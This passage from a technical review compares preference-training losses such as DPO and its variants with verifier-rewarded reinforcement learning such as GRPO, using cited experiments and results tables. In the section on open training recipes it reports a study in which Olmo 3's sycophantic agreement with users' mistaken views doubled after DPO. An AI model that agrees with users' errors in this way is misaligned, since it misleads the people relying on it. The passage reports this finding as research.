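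Length is harder to correct for. Raters and automatic judges may prefer longer answers, in which case the label gap partly measures length. An implicit reward is also a sum over tokens, so small changes at each token can add up to a large reward margin in a long answer, and a model may meet its offsets most easily that way. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiment with the 3B model, the offset from ratings raised the average length of AlpacaEval answers from 1,800 to 1,915 characters. That model beat DPO by a wide margin with UltraRM as the judge, but the length-controlled win rates of 12.4% and 11.7% were within each other's error range. At 8B, however, the same loss gave slightly shorter answers than DPO and a length-controlled win rate of 11.2% against 10.4%, so length can't be the whole explanation.

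The HelpSteer3-Preference results call for similar caution. For the 1B model, the four methods that combined a strength-based offset with unnormalized log-ratios produced answers 7% to 9% longer than DPO's. The version with length normalization produced answers almost the same length as DPO's and won by the widest margin, which suggests that correcting for length helped the offset work.

### Correctness scores and toxic answers

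None of this helps with an ordinary correctness pair. If a verifier gives 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, every pair has a label gap of 1, whether the wrong solution contains one slip or no sensible reasoning. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so ODPO becomes plain DPO. The scaled Bradley-Terry loss also becomes plain DPO, because it gives every pair a weight of 1. An offset proportional to the gap becomes a constant, which the developer could choose directly, as in SimPO. MMPO gives every pair the same soft label, which is equivalent to label smoothing. With c = 2.94, for instance, it is identical to smoothing with an error rate of 5%.

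A finer score, such as the fraction of tests passed, would make the gap vary again, but it may favour the wrong pairs. Suppose the chosen program passes all ten tests. The label gap is 0.2 against a program that passes eight and 0.7 against one that passes three, which gives logarithmic offsets of −1.6 and −0.36. ODPO would therefore push less on the program that is nearly right, although both rejected programs are broken and the subtler bug may be the one the developer most wants the model to avoid.

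Amini and colleagues treat toxicity as a matter of degree. Their first example of a strong preference is a pair in which one answer contains harmful or toxic content, and they give it a larger offset. This is reasonable within a set of graded pairs, since a toxic reply should count for more than a dull one. But the size of the difference doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. If a classifier rates two answers 0.9 and 0.5 for toxicity, and two others 0.4 and 0, both pairs have a gap of 0.4 and get the same offset. Even the chosen answer in the first pair may be one no developer would want, and only an absolute term could account for that.

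The offset also can't be positive if toxicity is a probability between 0 and 1, because no label gap can exceed 1 and its logarithm is never above zero. Even when the most toxic answer is paired with a harmless one, the loss treats the pair as DPO would. It reduces the push on all the others, so toxic answers stand out only because the remaining pairs count for less. Amini and colleagues judged success by average toxicity, which ODPO nearly halved. For content that a developer wants to rule out altogether, how often the model still produces it is more relevant.

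## The case for using correctness as a reward instead of making pairs

A verifier marks each answer on its own, and its verdict doesn't depend on any other answer. Some developers therefore skip the pairs and use the verdict itself as a reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. During training they sample answers from the model, have the verifier mark them, and make the correct ones more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its best-known algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and DeepSeek used on a large scale for its reasoning model R1. The objection to pairs is that they discard information about the answers left out of the pair and about how often the model solves the problem.

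### Eight answers to one problem

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to the baker's problem, of which two arrive at 56 euros and six do not. A developer who wants one correctness pair picks a right solution and a wrong one and drops the other six. Matching every right solution with every wrong one gives 2 × 6 = 12 pairs. GRPO uses the eight answers directly and gives each one an advantage:

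advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A right answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The update pushes each answer's log-probability up or down in proportion to its advantage. The full algorithm also limits how far a probability can move in one round and may add a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

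The table shows the push on each answer at the first step, averaged over the pairs or over the group.

| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | one up by 0.5β, the other unused | one down by 0.5β, five unused |
| DPO, all twelve pairs | each up by 0.25β | each down by 0.083β |
| GRPO | each up by 0.22 | each down by 0.07 |

All-pairs DPO and GRPO both push a right answer three times as hard as a wrong one. Their updates differ only in overall size, which adjusting the learning rate can correct. Using a single random pair gives the same ratio on average, because each right answer has a one-in-two chance of being picked and each wrong answer has a one-in-six chance. So at this step, dropping the other six answers makes the update noisier but does not bias it. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025)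 averaged the DPO loss over all such pairs and found no substantial change from using one random pair.

DPO and GRPO diverge after the first step. DPO's updates from a given pair shrink as the reward margin on that pair widens. GRPO draws new answers, so its updates shrink when the model solves the problem almost every time. If likelihood displacement shifts probability to other wrong solutions, as Yuan and colleagues feared, a fixed set of pairs may contain none of those solutions, leaving DPO no direct way to lower their probability. With fresh sampling, the model will soon produce one, which will fail the check and lose probability. Fresh sampling can therefore counter the displacement without an absolute term.

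### What each method learns from the pass rate

A problem's pass rate is the share of attempts at it that succeed. The last column of the next table shows the weight GRPO puts on the difference between the average right answer and the average wrong one.

| Right answers out of 8 | Possible pairs | DPO push, one pair | GRPO advantage, right | GRPO advantage, wrong | GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
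| 0 | 0 | none | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.5β | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.5β | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5β | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.5β | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | – | 0 |

A single preference pair looks the same whether the model solved the problem once or seven times. GRPO takes that frequency into account, so it strongly raises the probability of a rare correct answer and strongly lowers that of a rare incorrect one.

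When all eight answers are correct or all are incorrect, no correctness pair exists. GRPO gives no signal either, because every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics data, about half the problems in each batch dropped out for this reason. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled eight answers to each of 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty, and for 27 of them the answers were all correct or all incorrect.

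GRPO also judges an answer against others to the same problem, so it makes less use of the verdict on each answer than one would expect from the argument against pairs. Plain REINFORCE, an older method that uses the raw reward, would push up all eight solutions to a problem when all are right. This difference from GRPO matters little, because subtracting the group's average mainly reduces noise and does not change the direction of the average update. KTO, which takes one label per answer, would push down all eight when all are wrong. That difference matters more, but it still doesn't show the model what a right solution looks like.

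*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives what several methods maximise as a function of a problem's pass rate t. Plain REINFORCE maximises t itself. GRPO comes close to maximising arcsin(√t), and rejection sampling, which fine-tunes only on the answers that pass, comes close to maximising log t. The slope of each function gives the weight of a small gain in pass rate. A gain on a problem the model solves 2% of the time counts the same as an equal gain on one it solves half the time under REINFORCE, 3.6 times as much under GRPO and 25 times as much under rejection sampling. At a pass rate of 98%, the factors are 1, 3.6 and about 0.5.

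The same algebra applies to DPO's first step on a freshly sampled pair. If a problem has pass rate t, the gradient of t is t(1 − t) times the difference between the average gradients of right and wrong answers. DPO gives that difference a constant weight, so it raises the log-odds of solving the problem. Compared with raising the pass rate itself, this gives problems at 2% or 98% about 13 times as much weight relative to problems at 50%. In practice the extremes count for less, because DPO needs both a right and a wrong answer to form a pair, and at a pass rate of 2% only 15% of groups of eight contain a right answer.

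### Two samples and the relation to DPO

In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO is a form of DPO that makes its own pairs during training. They reduce the group to two answers. If both are right or both are wrong, the advantages are zero. If only one is right, its advantage is +1 and the other's is −1, so the two form a correctness pair with equal and opposite weights.

The pass rate still has an effect, but only on average. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, a right answer is paired with a wrong one in 75% of cases, so the average advantage is 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. A large group would give 1.73 and −0.58, which are the same numbers divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Wu and colleagues treat this division as a design choice of uncertain value, and Lanchantin and colleagues leave it out of their version of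 GRPO.

For larger groups, *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that GRPO's update on right-or-wrong rewards is a positively weighted average over all the pairs in the group, if one ignores the limit on step size. In the eight-answer example, each of the twelve pairs has a weight of 0.036. Both papers establish that GRPO and DPO compare right answers with wrong ones, but neither shows that the two methods train the same model. DPO's weights depend on the reference model and on how far training has already separated the pair, and its pairs may be months old. The class of "contrastive" losses that Wu and colleagues define is also broad, because right and wrong answers can have different coefficients. KTO seems to qualify too.

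Using correctness as a reward can avoid the infinite target that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found in DPO when labels are certain, because a reward of 1 is finite and a penalty for moving away from the reference model can balance it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the best model for a round of GRPO with such a penalty. That model multiplies the reference probability of every right answer by one factor and that of every wrong answer by another. With two right answers in eight, the advantages differ by 2.31, and the target reward margin is also 2.31. In practice, this protection is often weak. Chaudhry switches the penalty off, and Lanchantin and colleagues set its strength to 0.001. Without the division by the standard deviation, their advantages for a right and a wrong answer differ by 1, so the penalty would allow a log-probability gap of 1,000.

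*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that when GRPO uses two samples, its objective depends only on the sign of the reward difference. With graded answers, it therefore ignores how much better one answer is than the other, as DPO does. Ratings of 4.6 and 4.5 produce advantages of +1 and −1, and so do ratings of 5 and 1. Larger groups preserve some of the spacing between ratings.

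Wu and colleagues tested the two-sample version of GRPO by training three models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on mathematics using groups of 2 and 16 answers per problem. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the sampled answers and 21% of the training time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter models, average accuracy was slightly lower with groups of two in all 15 comparisons. The experiment shows that GRPO needs few answers per problem, but it supports the claimed similarity between GRPO and DPO only indirectly because it did not include a DPO run.

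### Fresh samples and the choice of loss

Comparing ordinary DPO with GRPO changes both the loss and the source of the answers, because DPO usually trains on answers collected beforehand and GRPO on answers from the current model. Lanchantin and colleagues separated the two effects by also running DPO on fresh samples. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program compared final answers with known solutions, and DPO used one random pair of a correct and an incorrect answer per problem. For chat, a reward model scored the replies, and DPO paired the best with the worst. The chat columns below give scores with GPT-4o as the judge. Each row combines results from two separately trained models, one for mathematics and one for chat.

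| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, answers from the starting model | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, sampling model updated every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1 | 54.3 |

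On Math500, fresh samples added 5 points to DPO, while the choice between DPO and GRPO changed the score by 0.6 points, well within the standard error. On AlpacaEval, fresh samples added 23.4 points and the choice between the two methods changed the score by 3.7. GRPO led on Arena-Hard with this judge but trailed DPO, 55.0 to 60.1, when an older version of GPT-4 judged the same test. So fresh samples helped with graded answers as well as with correct-or-incorrect ones, and if anything they helped more with graded answers. In the mathematics comparison, the online DPO runs also renewed the reference model and the offline run did not, so the gain may not come from fresh samples alone. In the chat runs, the reference model stayed fixed.

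Lanchantin and colleagues also added the likelihood term of Pang, Yuan and colleagues to their online mathematics runs. It brought no benefit, and they point out that the chosen answers had not lost much probability even without it. An absolute term may therefore be most useful for pairs that the current model did not write.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a GRPO variant reached 58.0% on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, while DPO reached 49.1%. Li takes this gap as partly contradicting the equivalence of the two methods, but the DPO pairs were collected in advance, so the gap may reflect stale samples rather than the loss. GRPO's lead also appeared only in that setting. With 0.5 billion parameters, DPO led by 1.5 points, and on MATH all five methods finished within 0.54 points. Li did not run GRPO on the larger models.

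In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same data, once with GRPO and once with DPO. Average accuracy across seven tests, mostly of classification and factual questions, rose from 78.2% to 80.6% with GRPO and to 81.3% with DPO. Both models remained overconfident, as measured by the probability each gave to its answer, or to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

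Chaudhry's experiment tests whether a model can learn as much from right answers alone. GRPO and rejection sampling used the same problems and the same verifier, but only rejection sampling had its settings tuned. On problems the model could sometimes solve, GRPO reached 77.8% and rejection sampling 66.9%. Running rejection sampling in three rounds, with new samples from the current model each time, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The rest could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers or from its more frequent resampling (300 times against 3), and the experiment can't separate the two. Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems. With 64 attempts per problem, however, the untrained model already solved 98% of a test sample, slightly more than the GRPO models did, so training made success more reliable but did not extend it to problems the model couldn't already solve. These results come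 from one synthetic task and one base model.

### The order of stages in open recipes

Several developers who publish their methods train on pairs first and then use correctness as a reward. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the developers of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, two open model families, first fine-tune on example answers, then run DPO, then apply reinforcement learning with verified rewards. *Limite 1B* (2026) trains a small model in a similar order, starting with imitation of a stronger model, then a short DPO run, then reinforcement learning interleaved with short rounds of fine-tuning.

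These recipes introduce verified correctness in the reinforcement learning stage, and the DPO stage before it does not mainly teach correctness. The Olmo 3 preference data included 125,000 pairs that matched a large model's answer with a very small model's, and 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model. *Olmo 3* (2025) tested whether the DPO stage was worth keeping by running the same reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model with and without DPO first. The version with DPO did better overall, partly because it kept its earlier gains on tests that reinforcement learning does not improve, such as AlpacaEval.

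Faults from the preference stage can persist in the same way. In the sycophancy study, the rate at which Olmo 3 agreed with users' mistaken views more than doubled after DPO and remained high after reinforcement learning. A reward for correct answers to mathematics problems does not penalize such agreement.

Not all post-training includes a preference stage. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the common order. In its experiments, the model did better after reinforcement learning if it had first learned from a teacher's corrections to its own answers than if it had first been fine-tuned on the same texts.

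### What pairs still offer

The strongest reply in favor of pairs is that DPO can use fresh samples too. Its training step needs only two answers per problem, which takes less memory than a whole group. The samples can also be slightly out of date. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, DPO reached 58.9% on Math500 when the sampling model was at most 100 steps behind. Between updates to the sampling model, separate machines can generate and check answers in parallel, which is useful when a single attempt takes a long time. With the same update interval, training on chat was too unstable under the settings they used.

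Pairs also work when nobody can run a verifier during training. Lanchantin and colleagues removed proof problems from their data because matching final answers can't verify them. A specialist may need an hour to check a proof, but once they have marked one proof right and another wrong, any number of later DPO runs can reuse those labels. Labels in old datasets can also be reused when the graders are no longer available.

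Finally, pairs can train a model on problems it never solves. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO, and further sampling may not help. DPO can still train on a correctness pair whose right solution comes from a stronger model, as in part of UltraInteract.

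## The case that the choice of pairs matters more than the loss

When a model can't solve a problem, a stronger model can supply the chosen answer. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a weaker model can also supply it, as long as the rejected answer comes from an even weaker one. Together with later studies of preference data, their result suggests that the choice of pairs may matter more than the kind of label or the training loss.

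### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

The hypothesis covers pairs whose chosen answer is no better than what the model already produces. Fine-tuning on such answers does not help and often makes the model worse. Preference training on the pair can still teach the model to produce answers better than the chosen one, because the model can learn from what makes the chosen answer better than the rejected one.

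Geng and colleagues isolated the effect in a toy experiment that defined quality as the number of sections with bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes an average of 5.9 such sections per answer.

| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
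| DPO, 3 sections over 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards three sections, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the paired responses and far beyond that difference, until nearly every word was a heading. One would expect this overshoot from a loss without a finite target margin, and it shows that extrapolation isn't always an improvement.

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues rebuilt the preference data of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The original developers had collected answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to rate them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from the next smaller model in the same family, without any ratings. The table gives averages over 11 tests.

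| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | 63.0 |

The row for Qwen 1.5B is the strongest evidence, because that model is more than 11 points weaker than the starting model it helped to improve. The best result, from Qwen 3B, is less clear evidence. Qwen 3B matches the starting model on average but scores 63.1% on MATH, compared with the starting model's 31.2%, so part of the gain in mathematics may be ordinary learning from a better source. That doesn't explain the 5.5-point gain on GSM8K from Llama 3B's pairs, because Llama 3B scores slightly below the starting model there.

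The result of training depends on which answer in a pair is marked as preferred. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model raised its average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered the average to 63.2.

Nobody had checked these pairs for correctness, so they probably include both correct-or-incorrect and graded pairs. Labels based on model size matched GPT-4o's judgment on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B pairs. Relabeling the pairs with GPT-4o's judgments gave an average score of 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from the model-size labels.

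Geng and colleagues also prove a theorem about a much simpler learner, which sorts points into two classes. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. Suppose the cosine of that angle is 0.6 for the student, 0.4 for the better teacher and 0.2 for the worse one, which gives accuracies of about 70%, 63% and 56%. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The difference between the teachers has a component of 0.4 − 0.2 along the true direction, and the rest is error. The student can improve if

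(0.4 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.6²) > 0.6 × overlap

where the overlap measures how far that error points the same way as the student's own error. The left side is 0.128, so the overlap must stay below 0.21. With many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular and the overlap is usually close to zero. Training must also stop in time, or the student starts to copy the teachers' errors.

The theorem is about correctness pairs with very noisy labels. With two classes, a pair affects the student only when the teachers disagree, and then exactly one of them is right. If the teachers' errors are independent, the better teacher is right in 57% of those cases. So the proof shows that a student can learn even when the wrong answer is marked as chosen in 43% of these pairs. It doesn't cover pairs of acceptable answers that differ in quality.

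### Correct and incorrect answers in all four combinations

*Decomposing the Delta* (April 2026) applies the hypothesis to reasoning. It separates the difference in ability between the models that wrote the answers from the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair. Its experiments train an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics problems and test it on mathematics, science and code.

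In one comparison, the researchers trained the model on pairs of right and wrong solutions from DeepSeek-R1, sorted by a verifier. In another, they took every chosen solution from a 7-billion-parameter model called s1 and every rejected one from its 3-billion-parameter version, without checking any of them. DPO improved the model by similar amounts with both sets. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions improved the model when they came from DeepSeek-R1 but made it worse when they came from s1.

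The most direct test of correctness used 3,500 problems, and a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote all the solutions. The researchers paired the solutions in every combination of correct and incorrect, then ran DPO on each set of pairs. The starting model scored about 71.1% on the mathematics tests.

| Chosen | Rejected | Mathematics | Science and other technical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
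| Correct | Incorrect | 73.0% | 57.26% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 71.9% | 57.09% |
| Correct | Correct | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.72% |
| Incorrect | Correct | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.63% |

Even the model that learned to prefer wrong solutions to right ones improved at mathematics. *Decomposing the Delta* concludes that correctness contributes to the gain but does not dominate it, and that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning.

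The results can also be read as showing a small effect. Every combination gained at least 0.8 points, and the usual one gained 1.9, so the choice of combination accounts for up to 1.1 of those 1.9 points, which is more than half of a small gain. On the technical subjects, the combinations differed by at most 0.63 points. A wrong rejected answer added about 0.5 points there, and a right chosen answer added about 0.1.

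Reasoning quality alone also doesn't explain the improvement with reversed pairs. If two runs use the same answers in opposite order, their first DPO updates are exact opposites, so an update that helps one run should hurt the other. Both runs can still improve if they use different answers to the same problems, or if the benefit comes from later steps. The researchers also kept the best-performing checkpoint of each run before convergence, which tends to turn random fluctuation into a small apparent gain and may have contributed to the improvement.

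The four-way test trained one model, already strong in mathematics, with one loss, so it doesn't show whether the best loss depends on the kind of label. Under DPO, the probability of a wrong chosen answer only has to rise relative to that of the rejected one. A loss with an absolute term would raise the probability of a wrong solution in two of the four sets, and the results might then differ more.

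### How good the chosen answer is

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. They derive the model that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by

(frequency among chosen answers ÷ frequency among rejected answers)^(1/β)

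Two sets of rejected answers can therefore lead to nearly the same model if they differ only in texts that hardly ever appear as chosen. A further theorem states that DPO can't raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data, but this holds only if the model learns every answer separately. Shared parameters can let a language model go far beyond its data. Geng and colleagues' model, for example, learned to write 81 sections from answers with two and three.

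Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint as Geng and colleagues. They scored five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt with a reward model and ranked them. The results are averages over three runs, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 12.7% | 76.8% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 80.4% |
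| Best | Low | 34.5% | 80.8% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 79.0% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 79.5% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 78.6% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 79.3% |

Changing the rejected answer moved the AlpacaEval score by up to 2.9 points, and changing the chosen answer moved it by up to 10.7. On GSM8K, either change moved the score by up to 1.8 points. So raising the quality of the chosen answers has a clear advantage for chat, but these results don't show one for school mathematics.

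Improving the chosen answer while keeping the rejected one the same also widens the quality gap between them. Pan and colleagues therefore built further sets of pairs in which they controlled the chosen answer's quality and the gap separately.

| Average score of chosen answers | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
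| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

When the chosen answers were identical, widening the gap by 1.6 points on the reward model's scale added 1.4 percentage points, and widening it by 3.2 added 0.8. When the gaps were nearly equal, raising the chosen answer's score by 2.2 points added 8.7 percentage points, and raising it by 3.0 added 7.1. However, a reward model defined quality here and another automatic judge of preference measured success, so both may be biased toward the same style.

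Geng and colleagues appear to contradict Pan and colleagues. They found that improving the chosen answers stopped helping once those answers were as good as the ones from the model being trained. DPO with chosen answers from Qwen 3B brought larger gains than fine-tuning on answers from Qwen 72B. The disagreement comes partly from how success was measured. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 tests, and AlpacaEval 2 is only one of them. In their three small-model runs, the AlpacaEval score after DPO ranged from 15.8% to 36.1%, but the overall average only from 59.3 to 63.4. Some of Pan and colleagues' weaker chosen answers may also have been worse than the model's own, and Geng and colleagues' results show that quality still matters below that level.

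Pan and colleagues also identify a case in which DPO nearly becomes fine-tuning, where the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current model. The gradient of the log-probability, averaged over a model's own samples, is zero because the probabilities must add up to one. Early in training, when every pair has about the same weight, the downward push on the rejected answers therefore cancels on average, leaving the upward push on the chosen ones. In the experiment, this version of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 79.7% on GSM8K, against 35.8% and 79.5% for fine-tuning on the same chosen answers. A developer who pairs an answer key's solutions with the model's own attempts would be close to this case. However, a verifier removes the correct attempts from the rejected side, so the average is no longer zero and the wrong answers contribute to the gradient.

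### How much the loss matters under equal tuning

Comparisons of losses often use settings that favor one loss. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tested eight losses from the same starting model, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Four of the losses compare the two answers, and the other four score each answer separately. The table shows win rates for summaries of Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and for chat on Arena-Hard with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback.

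| Loss | What it acts on | Summaries, 3B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | the difference | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | the difference | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | the difference | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | the difference | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | each answer | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | each answer | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | each answer | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | each answer | 87.2% | 13.5% |

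On summaries, the best and worst losses are 5.4 points apart. Tuning β had raised ASFT's win rate on the same task by 43.4 points, so a poorly chosen setting can lower the win rate far more than the wrong loss. IPO, which did badly in Kim and colleagues' experiments, performed about as well as DPO once tuned.

The chat results separate the losses more clearly than the paper's title suggests. Every loss that acts on the difference between the two answers beat every loss that acts on each answer separately, and the same happened with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The 3B model trained on UltraFeedback showed no clear separation. With matched tuning, which the earlier chat comparisons lacked, DPO did better than NCA on graded pairs.

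Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference to updates that shift both answers together. Suppose the chosen answer has a reward of 3 and the rejected answer has a reward of 1. The margin is 2, so DPO pushes the answers apart with a strength of 0.12. The loss −log σ(r(chosen)) − log σ(−r(rejected)) pushes the chosen answer up by only 0.05 but the rejected one down by 0.73, because the rejected reward is above zero. The model already ranks the pair correctly, yet it receives a large update that mostly lowers the level of both rewards. In their account, this takes up capacity that the model could have used for harder pairs. A small model has too little capacity for the harder pairs in any case, and on an easy task the model has enough for both, so the difference appears at intermediate difficulty.

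The paper's evidence is only partial for correct-or-incorrect answers, where an absolute zero point is supposed to help. On mathematical reasoning tests with Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, the losses that act on the difference did as well as the others or better. This weakens the case from Eurus, where Yuan and colleagues used one setting for all losses. But the paper's comparison does not include KTO or DPO with a likelihood term.

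In one of the paper's preliminary experiments, after a separate round of fine-tuning, ORPO reached 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with its comparison term alone, but only 13.4% with its usual likelihood term added. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, by contrast, adding a likelihood term raised GSM8K accuracy well above that of plain DPO. A likelihood term, which trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, may therefore suit correctness pairs better than graded ones. But the two results come from different models, losses and ways of making pairs, so the kind of pair is only one possible reason for the difference.

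Other losses differ less than their derivations suggest. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, examines 33 training objectives, reduces 25 of them to standard forms and finds that DPO and nine others share one. Two objectives count as equivalent if they lead to the same ranking of answers. To reduce to a standard form, an objective must meet three conditions:

- anything it adds to the margin is a difference between scores of the two answers;
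- its weight depends only on the prompt;
- any further transformation of the margin preserves order.

This equivalence is weak, as Gaikwad acknowledges, because equivalent objectives can have different gradients and lead to different trained models. Label smoothing and robust DPO are both on the list of ten, yet on a pair labeled once, smoothing has a finite target margin and robust DPO does not. Both losses favor the same answer but differ in how strongly they favor it, and that strength is what distinguishes a certain label from an uncertain one.

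The proof doesn't make the losses that use the label gap redundant either. A weight equal to the gap varies between pairs on the same prompt, so it breaks the second condition. ODPO's logarithmic offset breaks the first because the offsets don't add up across pairs. For answers rated 5, 4 and 2, the offset is 0 between 5 and 4 and 0.69 between 4 and 2, but 1.10 between 5 and 2.

GRPO also differs from DPO in this scheme because the weight of a pair depends on the other answers in its group. In Gaikwad's example, two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 have advantages that differ by 2.0 when they are the only answers in the group. Adding answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 shrinks the difference to 0.89.

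### Conflicting advice on the size of the gap

Pan et al. note that earlier papers disagree about how large the label gap should be. Khaki et al. (2024) and Gou and Nguyen (2024) favoured large gaps, while Pattnaik et al. (2024) and Xiao et al. (2025) favoured moderate ones. Their advice is easier to reconcile after checking which gap each experiment measured and whether the chosen answers improved as that gap widened.

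Geng and colleagues built 21 training sets, one for each pairing of the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the gap for each set was the difference between the two models' average scores. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The two sets in which the 72B model's answers were preferred to those of the 14B or 32B model made the trained model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that the cause was lowering the probability of answers much better than the trained model's own. The harm may therefore have come from the quality of the rejected answers rather than the small size of the gap.

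In *Decomposing the Delta*, all the rejected answers came from the 3-billion-parameter s1 model, while the chosen answers came from increasingly capable models. As the average gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected answers grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points, results barely changed in mathematics but improved in science and code. The chosen answers also improved as the gap grew, so the experiment can't show that the gap caused the gain.

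In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) varied the gap while the quality of the chosen answers stayed almost the same. They studied Direct Nash Optimization, a game-theoretic method whose practical version amounts to repeated rounds of DPO. In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt, GPT-4o adds one of its own and rates them all from 0 to 6, and the method keeps pairs whose ratings differ by at least a set minimum. The table shows the effect of changing that minimum for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

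| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average chosen rating | Average rejected rating | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The win rates lie within 2.4 points of each other, so 1,815 pairs did about as well as 148,764. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that the gap matters little when the chosen answers stay the same. A larger gap might also have helped while the loss of data hurt, with the two effects cancelling out. Each win rate comes from a single run in 2024, with GPT-4o as the judge.

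Tsai and colleagues saw a larger change in a separate set of runs, where removing GPT-4o's own answers from the candidates lowered the win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%. This fits the view that good chosen answers are important, though the judge may simply favour text like its own.

| Study | Gap measured | Quality of chosen answers as the gap grew | Effect of a larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Between the average scores of two models | Varied with the models | Gains up to about 0.55 points, then none |
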